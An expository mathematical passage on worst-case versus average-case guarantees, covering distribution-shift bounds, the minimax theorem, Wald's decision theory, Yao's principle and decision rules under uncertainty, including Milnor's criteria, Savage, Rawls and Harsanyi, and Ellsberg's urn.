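$$\nu(F) = \sum_{x\in F}\nu(x) \;\le\; K\sum_{x\in F}\mu(x) = Kd$$

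If a change in the input distribution makes no input more than $K$ times as likely, a failure rate of $d$ can rise to at most $Kd$. With $K = 1{,}000$, for example, a failure rate of one in a million can rise to at most one in a thousand. When $Kd \le 1$, no smaller bound holds in general, because the change might make every failing input exactly $K$ times as likely.

The same argument shows that an expected cost grows at most $K$-fold if costs are never negative. With negative costs, the bound can fail. If two equally likely inputs have costs of 100 and −100, the average is 0, but doubling the first input's probability to 1 raises the average to 100.

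Another common measure of the gap between two distributions is their *total-variation distance* $D$, the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same set of inputs. It follows that $\nu(F) \le d + D$. This bound is weak for rare failures because it adds $D$ to $d$, whereas the other bound multiplies $d$ by a factor. If $d$ is one in a million and $D$ is 0.01, it allows a failure rate of just over 1%, which is about 10,000 times the old rate.

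Cryptographers face this problem when they must show that an attacker's chance of forging a signature stays tiny. In *Improved security proofs in lattice-based cryptography*, Bai, Langlois and colleagues point out that the additive bound is useful only if the distance is smaller than the probabilities in question. They instead used measures based on ratios, including the largest ratio $K$, which let them prove some schemes secure with smaller parameters.

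The additive bound is more useful when a few inputs are entirely new. *Statistical Learning under Heterogeneous Distribution Shift* (2023) gives the example of an input that is initially uniform over $n$ values and later uniform over those values and one new one. The new value initially had probability zero, so no finite $K$ exists for any $n$, but the total-variation distance is only $1/(n+1)$. For $n = 999$, the failure rate can rise by at most 0.1 percentage points.

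The two approaches can also be combined. For any threshold $t$, one can apply the ratio bound to the inputs that became at most $t$ times likelier and assume that the system fails on all the others:

$$\nu(F) \;\le\; t\,d + \nu\big(\{x : \nu(x) > t\,\mu(x)\}\big)$$

Suppose a server meets a queue of length $k$ with probability $0.5 \times 0.5^k$, and heavier traffic changes this to $0.4 \times 0.6^k$. The ratio of the new probability to the old is $0.8 \times 1.2^k$, which grows without limit, so again no finite $K$ bounds it. But queues of length 21 or less become at most 37 times likelier, and longer ones have a total probability of about 13 in a million under the heavier traffic. If the old failure rate was one in a million, the new one is at most about 37 + 13 = 50 in a million.

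For systems that read long sequences of inputs, $K$ can grow very quickly, because the ratios for independent steps multiply. If one input becomes 1% more likely at each step, a run of 1,000 such inputs becomes about 21,000 times as likely. For endless runs, even a tiny change in $p$ leaves no finite $K$, so this argument can't limit how much the average changes. The change can still be small, as it is for the controllers: when $p$ goes from 0.50 to 0.51, the responsive controller's average falls from 1.667 to 1.653.

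A system can also change a distribution through its choice of actions. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) studies *quantilizers*, which rank the actions in a set of human demonstrations by a score and choose at random from the top fraction $q$. The score might leave out some kind of harm, but with $q = 0.1$ no action becomes more than ten times as likely as it was in the demonstrations, so the expected harm is at most ten times the demonstrators'. There is no such limit if the system takes an action that the demonstrators never took.

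Carey tried the method on three simulated tasks with flawed scores. Quantilizers did better than systems trained to maximise the score, but in two of the tasks, including the only one where the theoretical guarantee applied, they did somewhat worse than a system that simply imitated the demonstrations. Carey notes that the trained quantilizers only approximate the ideal ones and learn from a limited sample of demonstrations.

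If nothing limits how the inputs may change, only the worst-case value bounds the new average. A finite $K$ gives a bound between the original average and the worst-case value. If each run has a small enough probability, the worst average that a given $K$ allows is the tail average over the worst $1/K$ of runs.

### A rising mean with shrinking runs

Even when the distribution is exactly right, the mean can be far from what happens in nearly every run. The standard example, which *Sleeping Kelly* attributes to Peters and Gell-Mann, is a repeated bet on a fair coin. The player bets all their wealth each round. Heads increases it by 50%, and tails reduces it by 40%.

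Expected wealth grows by 5% per round, because (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05. But one head and one tail multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so a player who gets equal numbers of each loses about 5.1% per round, since $\sqrt{0.9} \approx 0.949$. *The time interpretation of expected utility theory* (2018) states that the probability that an individual gambler's growth rate is about −5% approaches one as time passes.

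After two rounds, \$100 has become \$225, \$90, \$90 or \$36, all equally likely. The mean is \$110.25, although three of the four outcomes are losses. After 100 rounds, the mean is about \$13,150, but a player with 50 heads has 52 cents. A player needs at least 56 heads to come out ahead, which has a probability of about 14%. After 1,000 rounds, only about one player in 7,000 is ahead.

*Cooperation in a non-Ergodic World on a Network* (2024) explains that the mean grows because of a few very lucky players. In the 100-round game, more than half of the expected wealth comes from runs with at least 71 heads, and only about one run in 60,000 has that many. Among a thousand players, probably none would get that many, so their average wealth would usually be far below \$13,150. An average-case guarantee over "many runs" can therefore require a very large number of them.

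The problem comes from the multiplication. *Evaluating gambles using dynamics* (2014) compares this game with one in which gains and losses are added instead. If a player wins \$50 or loses \$40 at every round, whatever their current wealth, and can borrow when necessary, the average gain per round approaches \$5 with probability 1. After 1,000 rounds, only about one player in 4,500 has lost money. The long-run averages of the two controllers are also calculated from sums, so the mean describes nearly all of their runs.

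The design that maximises the mean can also differ from the one that does best in a typical run. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (2026) considers a learning agent that chooses what fraction $\alpha$ of its wealth to bet. The expected wealth grows by a factor of $1 + 0.05\alpha$ per round, so an agent that maximises it should bet as much as possible. In a typical long run, however, the growth factor per round is

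$$\sqrt{(1+0.5\alpha)(1-0.4\alpha)}$$

This is highest at $\alpha = 1/4$, where wealth grows by about 0.6% per round.

Maximizing an average can still lead to this smaller bet if the value of a run is the logarithm of the final wealth. Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition, so the mean logarithm of wealth grows at the same rate as the logarithm does in almost every long run. When the player bets everything, the expected logarithm falls by about 0.053 per round, which corresponds to the typical loss of 5.1%.

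## How the minimax theorem connects the two measures

By the *minimax theorem*, if a designer may choose between systems at random, the best worst-case value the designer can achieve equals the best average-case value under the hardest input distribution. John von Neumann proved this in 1928 for two-player games in which each side has finitely many options and one side's loss is the other's gain. In the 1940s, the statistician Abraham Wald applied the same idea to decisions based on data.

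### Wald's framework

Wald studied people who must act without knowing the true state of the world. For example, a program choosing a network route may not know whether the main line is congested, but it can send a test message and time it. Armstrong, Kitagawa and Tetenov (2025), in *Statistical Decision Theory and Empirical Practice*, describe the general problem. There is an unknown state $\theta$, some data $Y$ whose probabilities depend on the state, and a loss $L(\theta, a)$ from taking action $a$ in state $\theta$. A *decision rule* $\delta$ assigns an action to each possible observation. The *risk* of the rule in a given state is its expected loss there:

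$$R(\theta, \delta) = \mathbb{E}_\theta\big[L(\theta, \delta(Y))\big]$$

A decision rule is a simple kind of system, and the state is an input that the system cannot see directly. Lower losses are better.

The risk averages over the noise in the data, but it is still a separate number for each state. The two usual ways to combine these numbers are

$$R_{\max}(\delta) = \sup_\theta R(\theta,\delta), \qquad R_{\text{Bayes}}(\pi,\delta) = \mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\pi}\big[R(\theta,\delta)\big]$$

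A rule's *maximum risk* is a worst-case value, and its *Bayes risk* is an average-case value under a *prior* $\pi$, which is a distribution over the states. A *minimax rule* has the lowest possible maximum risk, known as the *minimax risk*. A *Bayes rule* for $\pi$ has the lowest possible Bayes risk under $\pi$.

Wald did not insist on either criterion. In the slides *Statistical Decision Theory for Treatment Choice*, Manski summarises Wald's procedure in three steps: list the states that seem possible, discard any rule if another does at least as well in every state and better in at least one, and then use some criterion to choose among the remaining rules.

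### A worked loss table

Suppose system A loses 0 on input $x$ and 10 on input $y$, while system B loses 6 on $x$ and 4 on $y$. The designer must choose a system before the input arrives, with no data about which input it will be.

| Choice | Loss on $x$ | Loss on $y$ | Worst expected loss | Average if $x$ and $y$ are equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| B | 6 | 4 | 6 | 5 |
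| A with probability 1/6, otherwise B | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

B is the best single system, with a worst loss of 6. A designer who picks A with probability $p$ has an expected loss of $6(1-p)$ on $x$ and $10p + 4(1-p) = 4 + 6p$ on $y$. Raising $p$ lowers the first and raises the second, so the worst expected loss is smallest when the two are equal, at $p = 1/6$, where both are 5.

Suppose the designer knows that $x$ has probability $q$. System A then loses $10(1-q)$ on average and B loses $6q + 4(1-q) = 4 + 2q$. The designer should choose B when $q = 0$, losing 4, and A when $q = 1$, losing nothing. The lower of the two averages is highest when they are equal, at $q = 1/2$, where both are again 5. The *least favourable distribution* therefore gives each input a probability of one half.

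The largest loss in the table occurs on $y$, but if $y$ were certain, the designer could choose B and lose only 4. An even chance of $x$ and $y$ is harder for the designer because neither system suits both inputs.

Data can lower the loss. Suppose a sensor identifies the input correctly 80% of the time. A rule that picks A when the sensor reports $x$ and B when it reports $y$ has a risk of 0.2 × 6 = 1.2 on $x$ and 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 10 = 5.2 on $y$. The minimax rule follows the sensor with probability 1/3 and otherwise picks B, which gives a risk of 4.4 on both inputs. The least favourable distribution now gives $x$ a probability of only 1/5.

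### Why the two values are equal

For finitely many systems $S$ and inputs $x$, with $p$ a distribution over systems and $\mu$ a distribution over inputs, the theorem is

$$\min_p \max_x \sum_S p(S)\,L(x,S) \;=\; \max_\mu \min_S \sum_x \mu(x)\,L(x,S)$$

The left side is the best worst-case value, and the right side is the best average under the least favourable distribution.

The left side is never smaller than the right. If the system is drawn from any $p$ and the input from any $\mu$, the expected loss is at most the worst expected loss of $p$, because an average cannot exceed a maximum. It is also at least the average loss of the best system under $\mu$. In the example, the mixture has an expected loss of at most 5 on every input, and no system averages less than 5 under the even distribution. Because these bounds match, both the mixture and the even distribution are optimal.

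A picture explains why the two sides always meet. Plot each system as a point whose coordinates are its losses on $x$ and $y$, so that A is at (0, 10) and B at (6, 4). The mixtures of A and B fill the line segment between them. The points where both losses are at most $v$ form a region with its corner at $(v, v)$. As $v$ increases from 0, this region first touches the segment at (5, 5). The line that separates the region from the segment has the equation

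$$\tfrac12(\text{loss on } x) + \tfrac12(\text{loss on } y) = 5$$

The coefficients of the separating line are the least favourable distribution. With more systems and inputs, the segment becomes a many-sided solid. A flat surface can still separate it from the region because both sets are convex, meaning that each contains the straight line between any two of its points.

### When the values differ

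Without randomisation, only the segment's two endpoints are available. The best worst-case loss is then 6, while the best average loss under the least favourable distribution is still 5.

As in the earlier coin-toss example, randomising fails if the environment sees the result before it chooses. It can then answer A with $y$ and B with $x$, so the mixture's expected loss is (10 + 5 × 6)/6, or about 6.67, which is worse than using B every time. For randomising to work, the environment can know the probabilities 1/6 and 5/6, but it must not know which system the designer drew.

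Some problems don't need coin tosses, because the designer can average actions instead of choosing between them at random. Duanmu and Roy (2016), in *On Extended Admissible Procedures and their Nonstandard Bayes Risk*, prove a standard result of this kind for convex losses, such as squared error. For example, if someone estimates an unknown number $\theta$ by tossing a fair coin to choose between the guesses 0 and 10, the expected squared error is $(\theta-5)^2 + 25$. Always guessing 5 gives an error of $(\theta-5)^2$, which is lower by 25 for every $\theta$.

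The theorem can fail when there are infinitely many options, even with randomisation. Suppose the system and the environment each choose a whole number, and the system loses 1 if the environment's number is larger. Against any distribution over the system's numbers, the environment can choose a number so large that the system almost certainly loses. Against any distribution over the environment's numbers, the system can choose a number so large that it almost certainly avoids the loss. The best worst-case loss is therefore 1, while the best average loss is 0 under every distribution.

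Extra conditions rule out such cases. Delatte (2026), in *Existence of Maximin Priors and Statistical Minimax Theorems*, gives a version for infinitely many states. Its main conditions are:

- The space of actions is *compact*, which prevents sequences of actions from running off to infinity.
- The set of decision rules is closed and convex, so it contains its own limits and mixtures.
- The set of priors is convex.
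- For each state, the loss is *lower semi-continuous* in the action, so it cannot jump upwards at the limit of a sequence of actions.

The two values are then equal and a minimax rule exists, but there may be no least favourable distribution. The standard example is estimating an unknown number from a measurement that equals the number plus normally distributed noise with variance 1. If the estimate is the measurement itself, the expected squared error is 1 whatever the number is, and no rule has a lower maximum risk. If the number comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance $K$, the best rule multiplies the measurement by $K/(K+1)$ and has a Bayes risk of $K/(K+1)$, which is 0.9 for $K = 9$ and 0.99 for $K = 99$. The Bayes risk approaches 1 as $K$ grows, but no distribution of the number gives a Bayes risk of exactly 1.

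If the unknown number must lie in a bounded interval, a least favourable distribution exists, and it puts all its probability on finitely many points. Statisticians look for such distributions because computing one and then finding its Bayes rule is often the only practical way to find a minimax rule, as Delatte explains in *Some Existence Results for Maximin Priors in Statistical Minimax Theorems*.

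### Which rules are Bayes rules

One rule *dominates* another if its risk is no higher in any state and lower in at least one. A rule is *admissible* if no other rule dominates it. Admissibility is a weak requirement, since system A meets it despite a possible loss of 10.

Wald's *complete class theorems* connect admissible rules with averages. In the simplest case, with finitely many states and randomisation allowed, every admissible rule is a Bayes rule for some distribution. Conversely, a Bayes rule is admissible if its distribution gives every state a positive probability. System A is a Bayes rule when the probability of $x$ is at least 1/2, and B is one when it is at most 1/2. All mixtures of the two are Bayes rules when the probability is exactly 1/2.

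The theorem depends on randomisation. Suppose a third system, C, loses 5.5 on both inputs. The mixture of A and B dominates C, because it loses only 5 on each. But if the designer must pick a single system, nothing dominates C, and its worst loss is the lowest of the three. C still averages 5.5 under every distribution, while at least one of A and B averages 5 or less. So without randomisation, the best system in the worst case is not the best on average under any distribution.

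With infinitely many states, an admissible rule may be only a limit of Bayes rules. In the measurement example, using the measurement itself is admissible but isn't a Bayes rule for any distribution. It is the limit of the Bayes rules above as $K$ grows. A limit of Bayes rules can also be inadmissible. Armstrong (2020), in *Notes on Statistical Decision Theory with Applications to Regression for Econometrics II*, cites Charles Stein's discovery that using each measurement as its own estimate is inadmissible when someone estimates three or more such numbers at once and adds up the squared errors, even though the measurements are unrelated.

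*Admissibility is Bayes optimality with infinitesimals* (Duanmu, Roy and Schrittesser, 2021) allows a prior to assign infinitesimal probabilities, which are positive but smaller than every ordinary positive number. It shows that, roughly, a rule is admissible exactly when it is a Bayes rule for such a prior that gives every state a positive probability. This result requires neither compactness nor continuity.

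### Lower bounds for randomised algorithms

In 1977, the computer scientist Andrew Yao applied the minimax theorem to algorithms. A randomised program is a mixture of deterministic programs, because fixing the results of all its coin tosses in advance leaves a deterministic one. If there are finitely many programs and inputs, the theorem gives *Yao's principle*: the lowest worst-case expected cost of any randomised program equals the average cost of the best deterministic program under the hardest input distribution.

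*Yao's Principle* (Kesselheim, 2020) presents the principle as a tool for proving that no randomised program can do better than some limit. The proof needs an input distribution on which every deterministic program has an expected cost of at least $c$. Every randomised program then has an input on which its expected cost is at least $c$. This argument uses only the easy half of the minimax theorem, so the distribution doesn't have to be the hardest one, although a poor choice gives a weak limit.

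Erickson's search for the one nut among $n$ that fits a bolt shows how this works. Suppose the right nut is equally likely to be in any position. Each failed test rules out one nut and reveals nothing about the others, so a deterministic program can do no better than test the nuts in some fixed order. The right nut is equally likely to come first, second or anywhere else in that order, and the program can skip the last test because only one nut would remain. The average number of tests is therefore

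$$\frac{1 + 2 + \dots + (n-1) + (n-1)}{n} = \frac{n+1}{2} - \frac1n$$

This equals the expected cost of testing the nuts in random order, so no randomised program can guarantee a lower one.

A similar principle applies to programs that have a fixed budget of steps and may give wrong answers. Some randomised program within the budget is right with probability at least 99% on every input if and only if, for every input distribution, some deterministic program within the budget is right with probability at least 99% on an input drawn from that distribution.

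### One distribution that is hard for every algorithm

The least favourable distribution in the minimax theorem depends on the systems under comparison. However, *Average case complexity under the universal distribution equals worst-case complexity* (Li and Vitanyi, 1992) showed that a single distribution can make the average running time of every algorithm grow as fast as its worst case.

This *universal distribution* gives an input $x$ the probability

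$$m(x) = 2^{-K(x)}$$

where $K(x)$ is the *Kolmogorov complexity* of $x$, the length in bits of the shortest program that prints it. (The programs are in a language where no program is the beginning of another.) A list of a million zeros has a short program and therefore a relatively high probability. A typical list of a million random digits has no program much shorter than itself, so its probability is tiny.

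The proof uses the fact that $m$ is never much smaller than any other distribution that a program can approximate from below. For each such distribution $P$, there is a constant $c$ with $P(x) \le c\,m(x)$ for every $x$. This is the same kind of ratio bound as the one for a change of input distribution. If $T(n)$ is the worst-case running time of an algorithm on inputs of length $n$, the argument has three steps:

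1. A program can find a slowest input of length $n$ by running the algorithm on all inputs of that length. If several are equally slow, it takes the first in alphabetical order.
2. Let $P$ give this input all the probability that $m$ assigns to inputs of length $n$, and give the other inputs of that length none. A program can approximate $P$ from below, so the ratio bound applies.
3. The slowest input therefore has at least $1/c$ of the probability that $m$ assigns to length $n$, and the average running time is at least $T(n)/c$.

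Since the average cannot exceed $T(n)$ either,

$$\frac{T(n)}{c} \;\le\; T_{\text{avg}}(n) \;\le\; T(n)$$

Li and Vitanyi's main example is Quicksort, a sorting algorithm whose average time grows like $n\log n$ when all inputs are equally likely. Its worst-case time grows like $n^2$ and typically occurs on lists that are sorted or nearly sorted. Such lists are easy to describe, so they have high probability under $m$, and the average time under $m$ also grows like $n^2$.

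The constant $c$ doesn't depend on $n$, but it grows exponentially with the length of the shortest program for $P$. A program of 100 bits could give a constant of around $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$. The result therefore concerns growth rates, and the average for lists of any practical size could still be far below the worst case.

Li and Vitanyi argued that $m$ is a better guide to practice than the uniform distribution, because real inputs often come from simple computable processes. But $m$ matches such a process only up to factors that can be very large, and no program can compute $m$ exactly. Antunes and Fortnow (2005), in *Time-Bounded Universal Distributions*, studied a version of $m$ that counts only programs that print $x$ within a time limit. Under an assumption about the difficulty of certain computations, this version plays a similar role for distributions that a program can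 sample from efficiently.

### A distribution nobody has to believe

These theorems make it possible to describe many worst-case choices in terms of averages. Kuzmics (2017), in *Abraham Wald's complete class theorem and Knightian uncertainty*, showed that someone who follows Wald's approach always chooses as if maximising expected utility under some distribution, even when using the minimax rule. That distribution may be only a product of the calculation.

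In the A/B example, the least favourable distribution gave $x$ a probability of 1/2. That probability fell to 1/5 when the designer gained a sensor. Without the sensor, raising A's loss on $y$ from 10 to 100 changes it to 16/17. Neither change is evidence about how often $x$ occurs, and a person's beliefs about the inputs should not depend on how badly one of the available systems would handle them.

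In his 1950 book, quoted by Manski, Wald recommended the minimax rule for cases where the experimenter doesn't know a prior or none exists. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Least-favourable distribution* notes that in practice people usually look for a decision that limits the maximum loss and are not guided by the least favourable distribution itself.

Someone who did believe in the least favourable distribution might also choose differently. At even odds, A, B and their mixtures all average 5, so a person who cares only about the average has no reason to avoid A, despite its possible loss of 10. A person who uses the minimax rule strictly prefers the mixture that picks A with probability 1/6. Delatte points out more generally that if a least favourable distribution exists, every minimax rule is a Bayes rule for it under his conditions, but a Bayes rule for it need not be minimax.

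The theorem also gives no information about a system's average on the inputs it receives in practice. If $x$ occurs 90% of the time, A averages 1, B averages 5.8 and the minimax mixture still averages 5, so a designer who knew how often $x$ occurs would choose A.

The average-case description applies to a complete plan chosen in advance, and may fail if a person decides only after seeing the data. *Limit Orders and Knightian Uncertainty* (Greinecker and Kuzmics, 2020) gives an example from finance. An investor who dislikes unknown probabilities and can see an asset's price may refuse to trade over a wide range of prices, which nobody maximising expected utility under a single distribution would do. If the same investor must place limit orders, which fix in advance the prices at which to buy or sell, their behaviour is indistinguishable from that of an expected-utility maximiser.

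## Arguments over which rule a rational chooser should follow

The mathematician John Milnor's *Games Against Nature* (1951) compares rules for choosing when nobody knows how likely each possible state of the world is. In his best-known example, a person must choose one of four acts, and the payoff depends on which of four states is true.

| Act | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 | Average | Worst | Best | Largest regret |
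|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1.25 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| 4 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 1 |

No act in the table dominates another. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) reports a consensus that decisions should respect dominance, and calls the choice among undominated acts the hard part. Four well-known rules each pick a different act:

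- *Equal weighting*, also called Laplace's rule, treats the states as equally likely. It picks act 1, which has the highest average.
- *Maximin* picks act 2, the only act that cannot pay 0.
- *Hurwicz's rule* scores an act as $\alpha \times \text{best} + (1-\alpha) \times \text{worst}$, where $\alpha$ is the chooser's degree of optimism, from 0 to 1. The scores are $2\alpha$, 1, $4\alpha$ and $3\alpha$, so it picks act 3 whenever $\alpha$ is above 1/4.
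- *Minimax regret* picks act 4. An act's regret in a state is the gap between its payoff and the best payoff that any act offers there. Act 4 has a regret of 1 in every state, while each of the others has a regret of at least 2 somewhere.

The case for act 4 is weaker if the chooser can toss a coin. Tossing a fair coin to choose between acts 1 and 3 gives expected payoffs of (1, 3, 0, 0.5), which dominate those of act 4, and has the same largest regret. Manski and Tetenov point out in *Statistical Decision Theory Respecting Stochastic Dominance* (2023) that when a criterion rates several options as equally good, some of them may be dominated.

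### Milnor's axioms

Milnor asked how a good rule should respond when the table changes. The axioms below come from his work, and Puppe and Schlag restate most of them in *Choice under Complete Uncertainty when Outcome Spaces are State Dependent* (2006).

| Axiom | What it requires | Rules that break it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordering | The rule ranks all the acts, with no cycles | None |
| Symmetry | The labels of acts and states don't matter | None |
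| Domination | An act that pays more in every state ranks higher | None |
| Continuity | A ranking that holds in a series of tables also holds in the table they approach | None |
| Column duplication | Splitting a state into two with identical payoffs changes nothing | Equal weighting |
| Column linearity | Adding the same bonus to every act in one state changes nothing | Maximin, Hurwicz |
| Row adjunction | Adding a new act doesn't change the ranking of the others | Minimax regret |
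| Convexity | A coin toss between two equally good acts is at least as good as either | Hurwicz, if $\alpha > 0$ |

Small changes to the four-act table show each violation. Suppose state 2 is "it rains", and someone splits it into "it rains in the morning" and "it rains in the afternoon", each with the same payoffs as before. The averages become 1.4, 1, 1.6 and 1.4, so equal weighting switches from act 1 to act 3. If every act in the original table earns a bonus of 2 in states 3 and 4, the worst payoffs become 2, 1, 0 and 1, so maximin switches from act 2 to act 1. Hurwicz's rule also switches to act 1 if $\alpha$ is between 1/4 and 2/3.

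Adding a fifth act that pays (4, 0, 0, 0) shows how minimax regret violates row adjunction. The largest regrets for acts 1 to 5 are now 2, 3, 4, 3 and 4, so the rule switches from act 4 to act 1, even though it does not choose the new act. Hurwicz's rule gives acts 3 and 5 the same score, $4\alpha$, but a coin toss between them has expected payoffs of (2, 2, 0, 0) and scores only $2\alpha$, which violates convexity.

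The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed his rule in 1951, but he was more interested in the general class of rules that look only at an act's best and worst outcomes. *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020) gives a simplified version of his argument for them:

1. With two states, symmetry makes the payoffs (0, 4) and (4, 0) equally good.
2. Splitting the second state in two makes (0, 4, 4) and (4, 0, 0) equally good.
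3. By symmetry again, (4, 0, 0) is as good as (0, 0, 4).
4. Therefore (0, 4, 4) and (0, 0, 4) are equally good, and so is anything between them, such as (0, 3, 4).

The middle payoff makes no difference. (The argument also needs row adjunction, to carry a ranking from one set of acts to another.)

If column linearity held as well, subtracting 4 from both acts' payoffs in the third state would not change their ranking, so (0, 4, 0) would be no better than (0, 0, 0). By symmetry, the same would be true of a payoff of 4 in any other single state, and adding these payoffs one state at a time would make (4, 4, 4) no better than (0, 0, 0). That contradicts domination, so no rule satisfies all of Milnor's axioms.

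People disagree about which axiom to give up. *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (2018) says there are convincing grounds for rejecting both equal weighting and minimax regret, and describes Hurwicz's argument as strong support for his rule. The lecture slides *Games Against Nature* (TU Delft, 2010) describe row adjunction as particularly important and column duplication as not important at all, and so favour equal weighting.

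Convexity narrows Hurwicz's class to maximin. Under any rule in the class, only the best and worst outcomes matter, so (4, 0, 0) and (0, 4, 0) are equally good. Convexity then makes their average, (2, 2, 0), at least as good as either. It can't be better, because its best outcome is lower and its worst is the same. Halving the best outcome therefore doesn't make the option worse, and neither does halving it again, so in the end only the worst outcome counts.

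Puppe and Schlag found a gap in this argument when payoffs in one state are always lower than in another, as a firm's profits might be in a recession compared with a boom. In their example, one act pays 0 in the bad state and 20 in the good one, while another pays 1 and 10. Maximin picks the second act. But if the only possible payoffs are 0 and 1 in the bad state and 10, 20 and 25 in the good one, a rule that ignores the bad state also satisfies the axioms Milnor used for maximin, and it picks the first act. The symmetry axiom doesn't exclude this rule, because swapping the two states would produce impossible payoffs. Puppe and Schlag show that maximin is again the only rule that satisfies the axioms if the ranges of payoffs overlap and one further axiom holds.

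### Savage's case for expected utility

A person who has probabilities for the states can avoid the conflict by giving up symmetry. If rain has a probability of 1/4, the probabilities of morning rain and afternoon rain add up to 1/4, so splitting rain into these two states doesn't change any average. The statistician Leonard Savage argued in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1972; first edition 1954) that consistent people must choose as if they had such probabilities.

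His central axiom is the *sure-thing principle*. Suppose a businessman is considering whether to buy a property and thinks the next presidential election matters. He decides that he would buy if he knew the Republican would win, and also if he knew the Democrat would win, so he should buy without knowing who will win. Formally, if two acts have the same consequences outside some event, the choice between them should not depend on what those shared consequences are.

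Maximin violates the sure-thing principle, under which a preference between two acts should not depend on states where they have the same payoff. Suppose act $f$ pays (4, 1, 10) in three states and act $g$ pays (2, 2, 10). Maximin prefers $g$ because its worst payoff is 2, while the worst payoff of $f$ is 1. If the shared payoff of 10 falls to 0, both acts have a worst payoff of 0 and maximin is indifferent, although nothing has changed in the states where they differ.

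The sure-thing principle is one of seven postulates in Savage's *representation theorem*. If a person's preferences satisfy all seven, there is exactly one probability distribution $P$, together with a utility function $u$, such that the person prefers $f$ to $g$ exactly when

$$\sum_s P(s)\,u(f(s)) \;>\; \sum_s P(s)\,u(g(s))$$

The utility function is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit.

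Savage derived probabilities from people's choices rather than from how confident they said they felt. If someone can win a dollar by picking a good egg, and they pick a brown egg over a white one, they consider the brown egg more likely to be good. Comparing bets on the egg with bets on a long series of coin tosses turns such preferences into numbers. A person who prefers betting on the egg to betting on an event with a probability of 0.8, but doesn't prefer it to betting on one with a probability of 0.9, gives the egg a probability between the two. Utilities then come from comparing outcomes with gambles whose probabilities are already settled.

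The theorem's postulates require only consistency, so a person who is nearly certain of something false can satisfy all of them. Savage compared the postulates to logic, which can show that a set of beliefs is contradictory but not which belief to drop. He admitted that he could not refute someone who knowingly preferred to violate the postulates, but said that finding a cycle in his own preferences made him as uncomfortable as catching himself in a contradiction.

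Savage hoped to use this theory to justify standard statistical methods, but later acknowledged that he had failed. His book instead gave economists their usual definition of a rational person, as the historian Nicola Giocoli describes in *From Wald to Savage* (2011).

### Harsanyi's objection and Rawls's reply

The best-known attack on maximin concerned its use in a theory of justice. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls imagined people choosing the principles of their society without knowing their own position in it. He argued that they should use maximin and "rank alternatives by their worst possible outcomes" (quoted in Sniedovich, *Wald's Mighty Maximin*). The result would be a society that makes its worst-off members as well off as possible.

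The economist John Harsanyi, in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (1975), replied that maximin leads to absurd decisions. Suppose someone in New York is offered a tedious, badly paid job there and an interesting, well-paid one in Chicago. Taking the Chicago job means catching a plane, which might crash.

| Choice | The plane would crash | The plane would not crash |
|---|---|---|
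| New York job | Poor job, alive | Poor job, alive |
| Chicago job | Dead | Good job, alive |

The two rules can disagree when a person must choose between a poor job in New York and a good job that requires a flight. Under maximin, the person should take the New York job however unlikely a crash is, because dying in a crash is the worst possible outcome. Under expected utility, the choice depends on the probability of a crash. If the poor job has a utility of 0, the good job 1 and death −1,000,000, the person should fly whenever that probability is below about one in a million.

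The table assumes that staying in New York carries no risk of death, so under maximin even a tiny risk of dying rules out leaving. If the person might also die in New York, the two choices tie, even if one is a thousand times as dangerous as the other.

Harsanyi thought that people in Rawls's original position should assume an equal chance of being anyone and maximise their expected utility. They would then choose the society with the highest average utility, which may not be the one where the worst-off person does best.

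Rawls had not recommended maximin for every choice. He listed three conditions that make it reasonable:

1. The chooser has no reliable way to estimate the probabilities.
2. The chooser cares little about gaining more than the minimum that maximin guarantees.
3. The other options have outcomes that the chooser could hardly accept.

Rawls considered a choice between an option that yields either 0 or $n$ and one that yields either $1/n$ or 1. With $n = 1{,}000$, someone following maximin gives up a possible 1,000 to secure a minimum of 0.001. Rawls accepted that this would be irrational for large enough $n$, but denied that people choosing the basic structure of a society face such a choice.

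The job example meets only the third of Rawls's conditions, because people have good estimates of the risk of flying and this person cares a great deal about the better job. The example therefore refutes maximin as a rule for all decisions, but not Rawls's narrower claim. Rawls also said in a 1974 article that he did not intend maximin for small-scale decisions. Harsanyi replied that his examples don't depend on scale and that a basic moral principle should not change with the number of people involved.

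They also disagreed about whether the first condition is ever met. Savage held that a person always has probabilities, because their choices reveal them. Rawls thought that probabilities without evidence were too weak a basis for a choice that people would have to justify to their descendants.

### Ellsberg's urn

Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 paper *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* described choices that no single probability distribution can explain. An urn contains 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone draws one ball at random, and each bet below pays according to its colour.

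| Bet | Red (30 balls) | Black | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| I: red | \$100 | 0 | 0 |
| II: black | 0 | \$100 | 0 |
| III: red or yellow | \$100 | 0 | \$100 |
| IV: black or yellow | 0 | \$100 | \$100 |

Many people prefer I to II and IV to III. In both cases, they choose the bet whose chance of winning they know, 1/3 for I and 2/3 for IV. But a person who maximises expected utility prefers I to II only if red is more likely than black, and prefers IV to III only if black is more likely than red. The choices also violate the sure-thing principle and Milnor's column linearity, because III and IV are I and II with a bonus of \$100 if the ball is yellow.

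A defender of Savage can call this pattern a mistake, like an error in logic. Ellsberg answered that many thoughtful people, including Savage himself, stood by their choices after he explained the conflict to them.

In 1989, Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed a rule that permits these choices. The chooser has a set $C$ of distributions instead of a single one, and picks the act with the highest guaranteed expected utility:

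$$\max_f\ \min_{P \in C}\ \mathbb{E}_P[u(f)]$$

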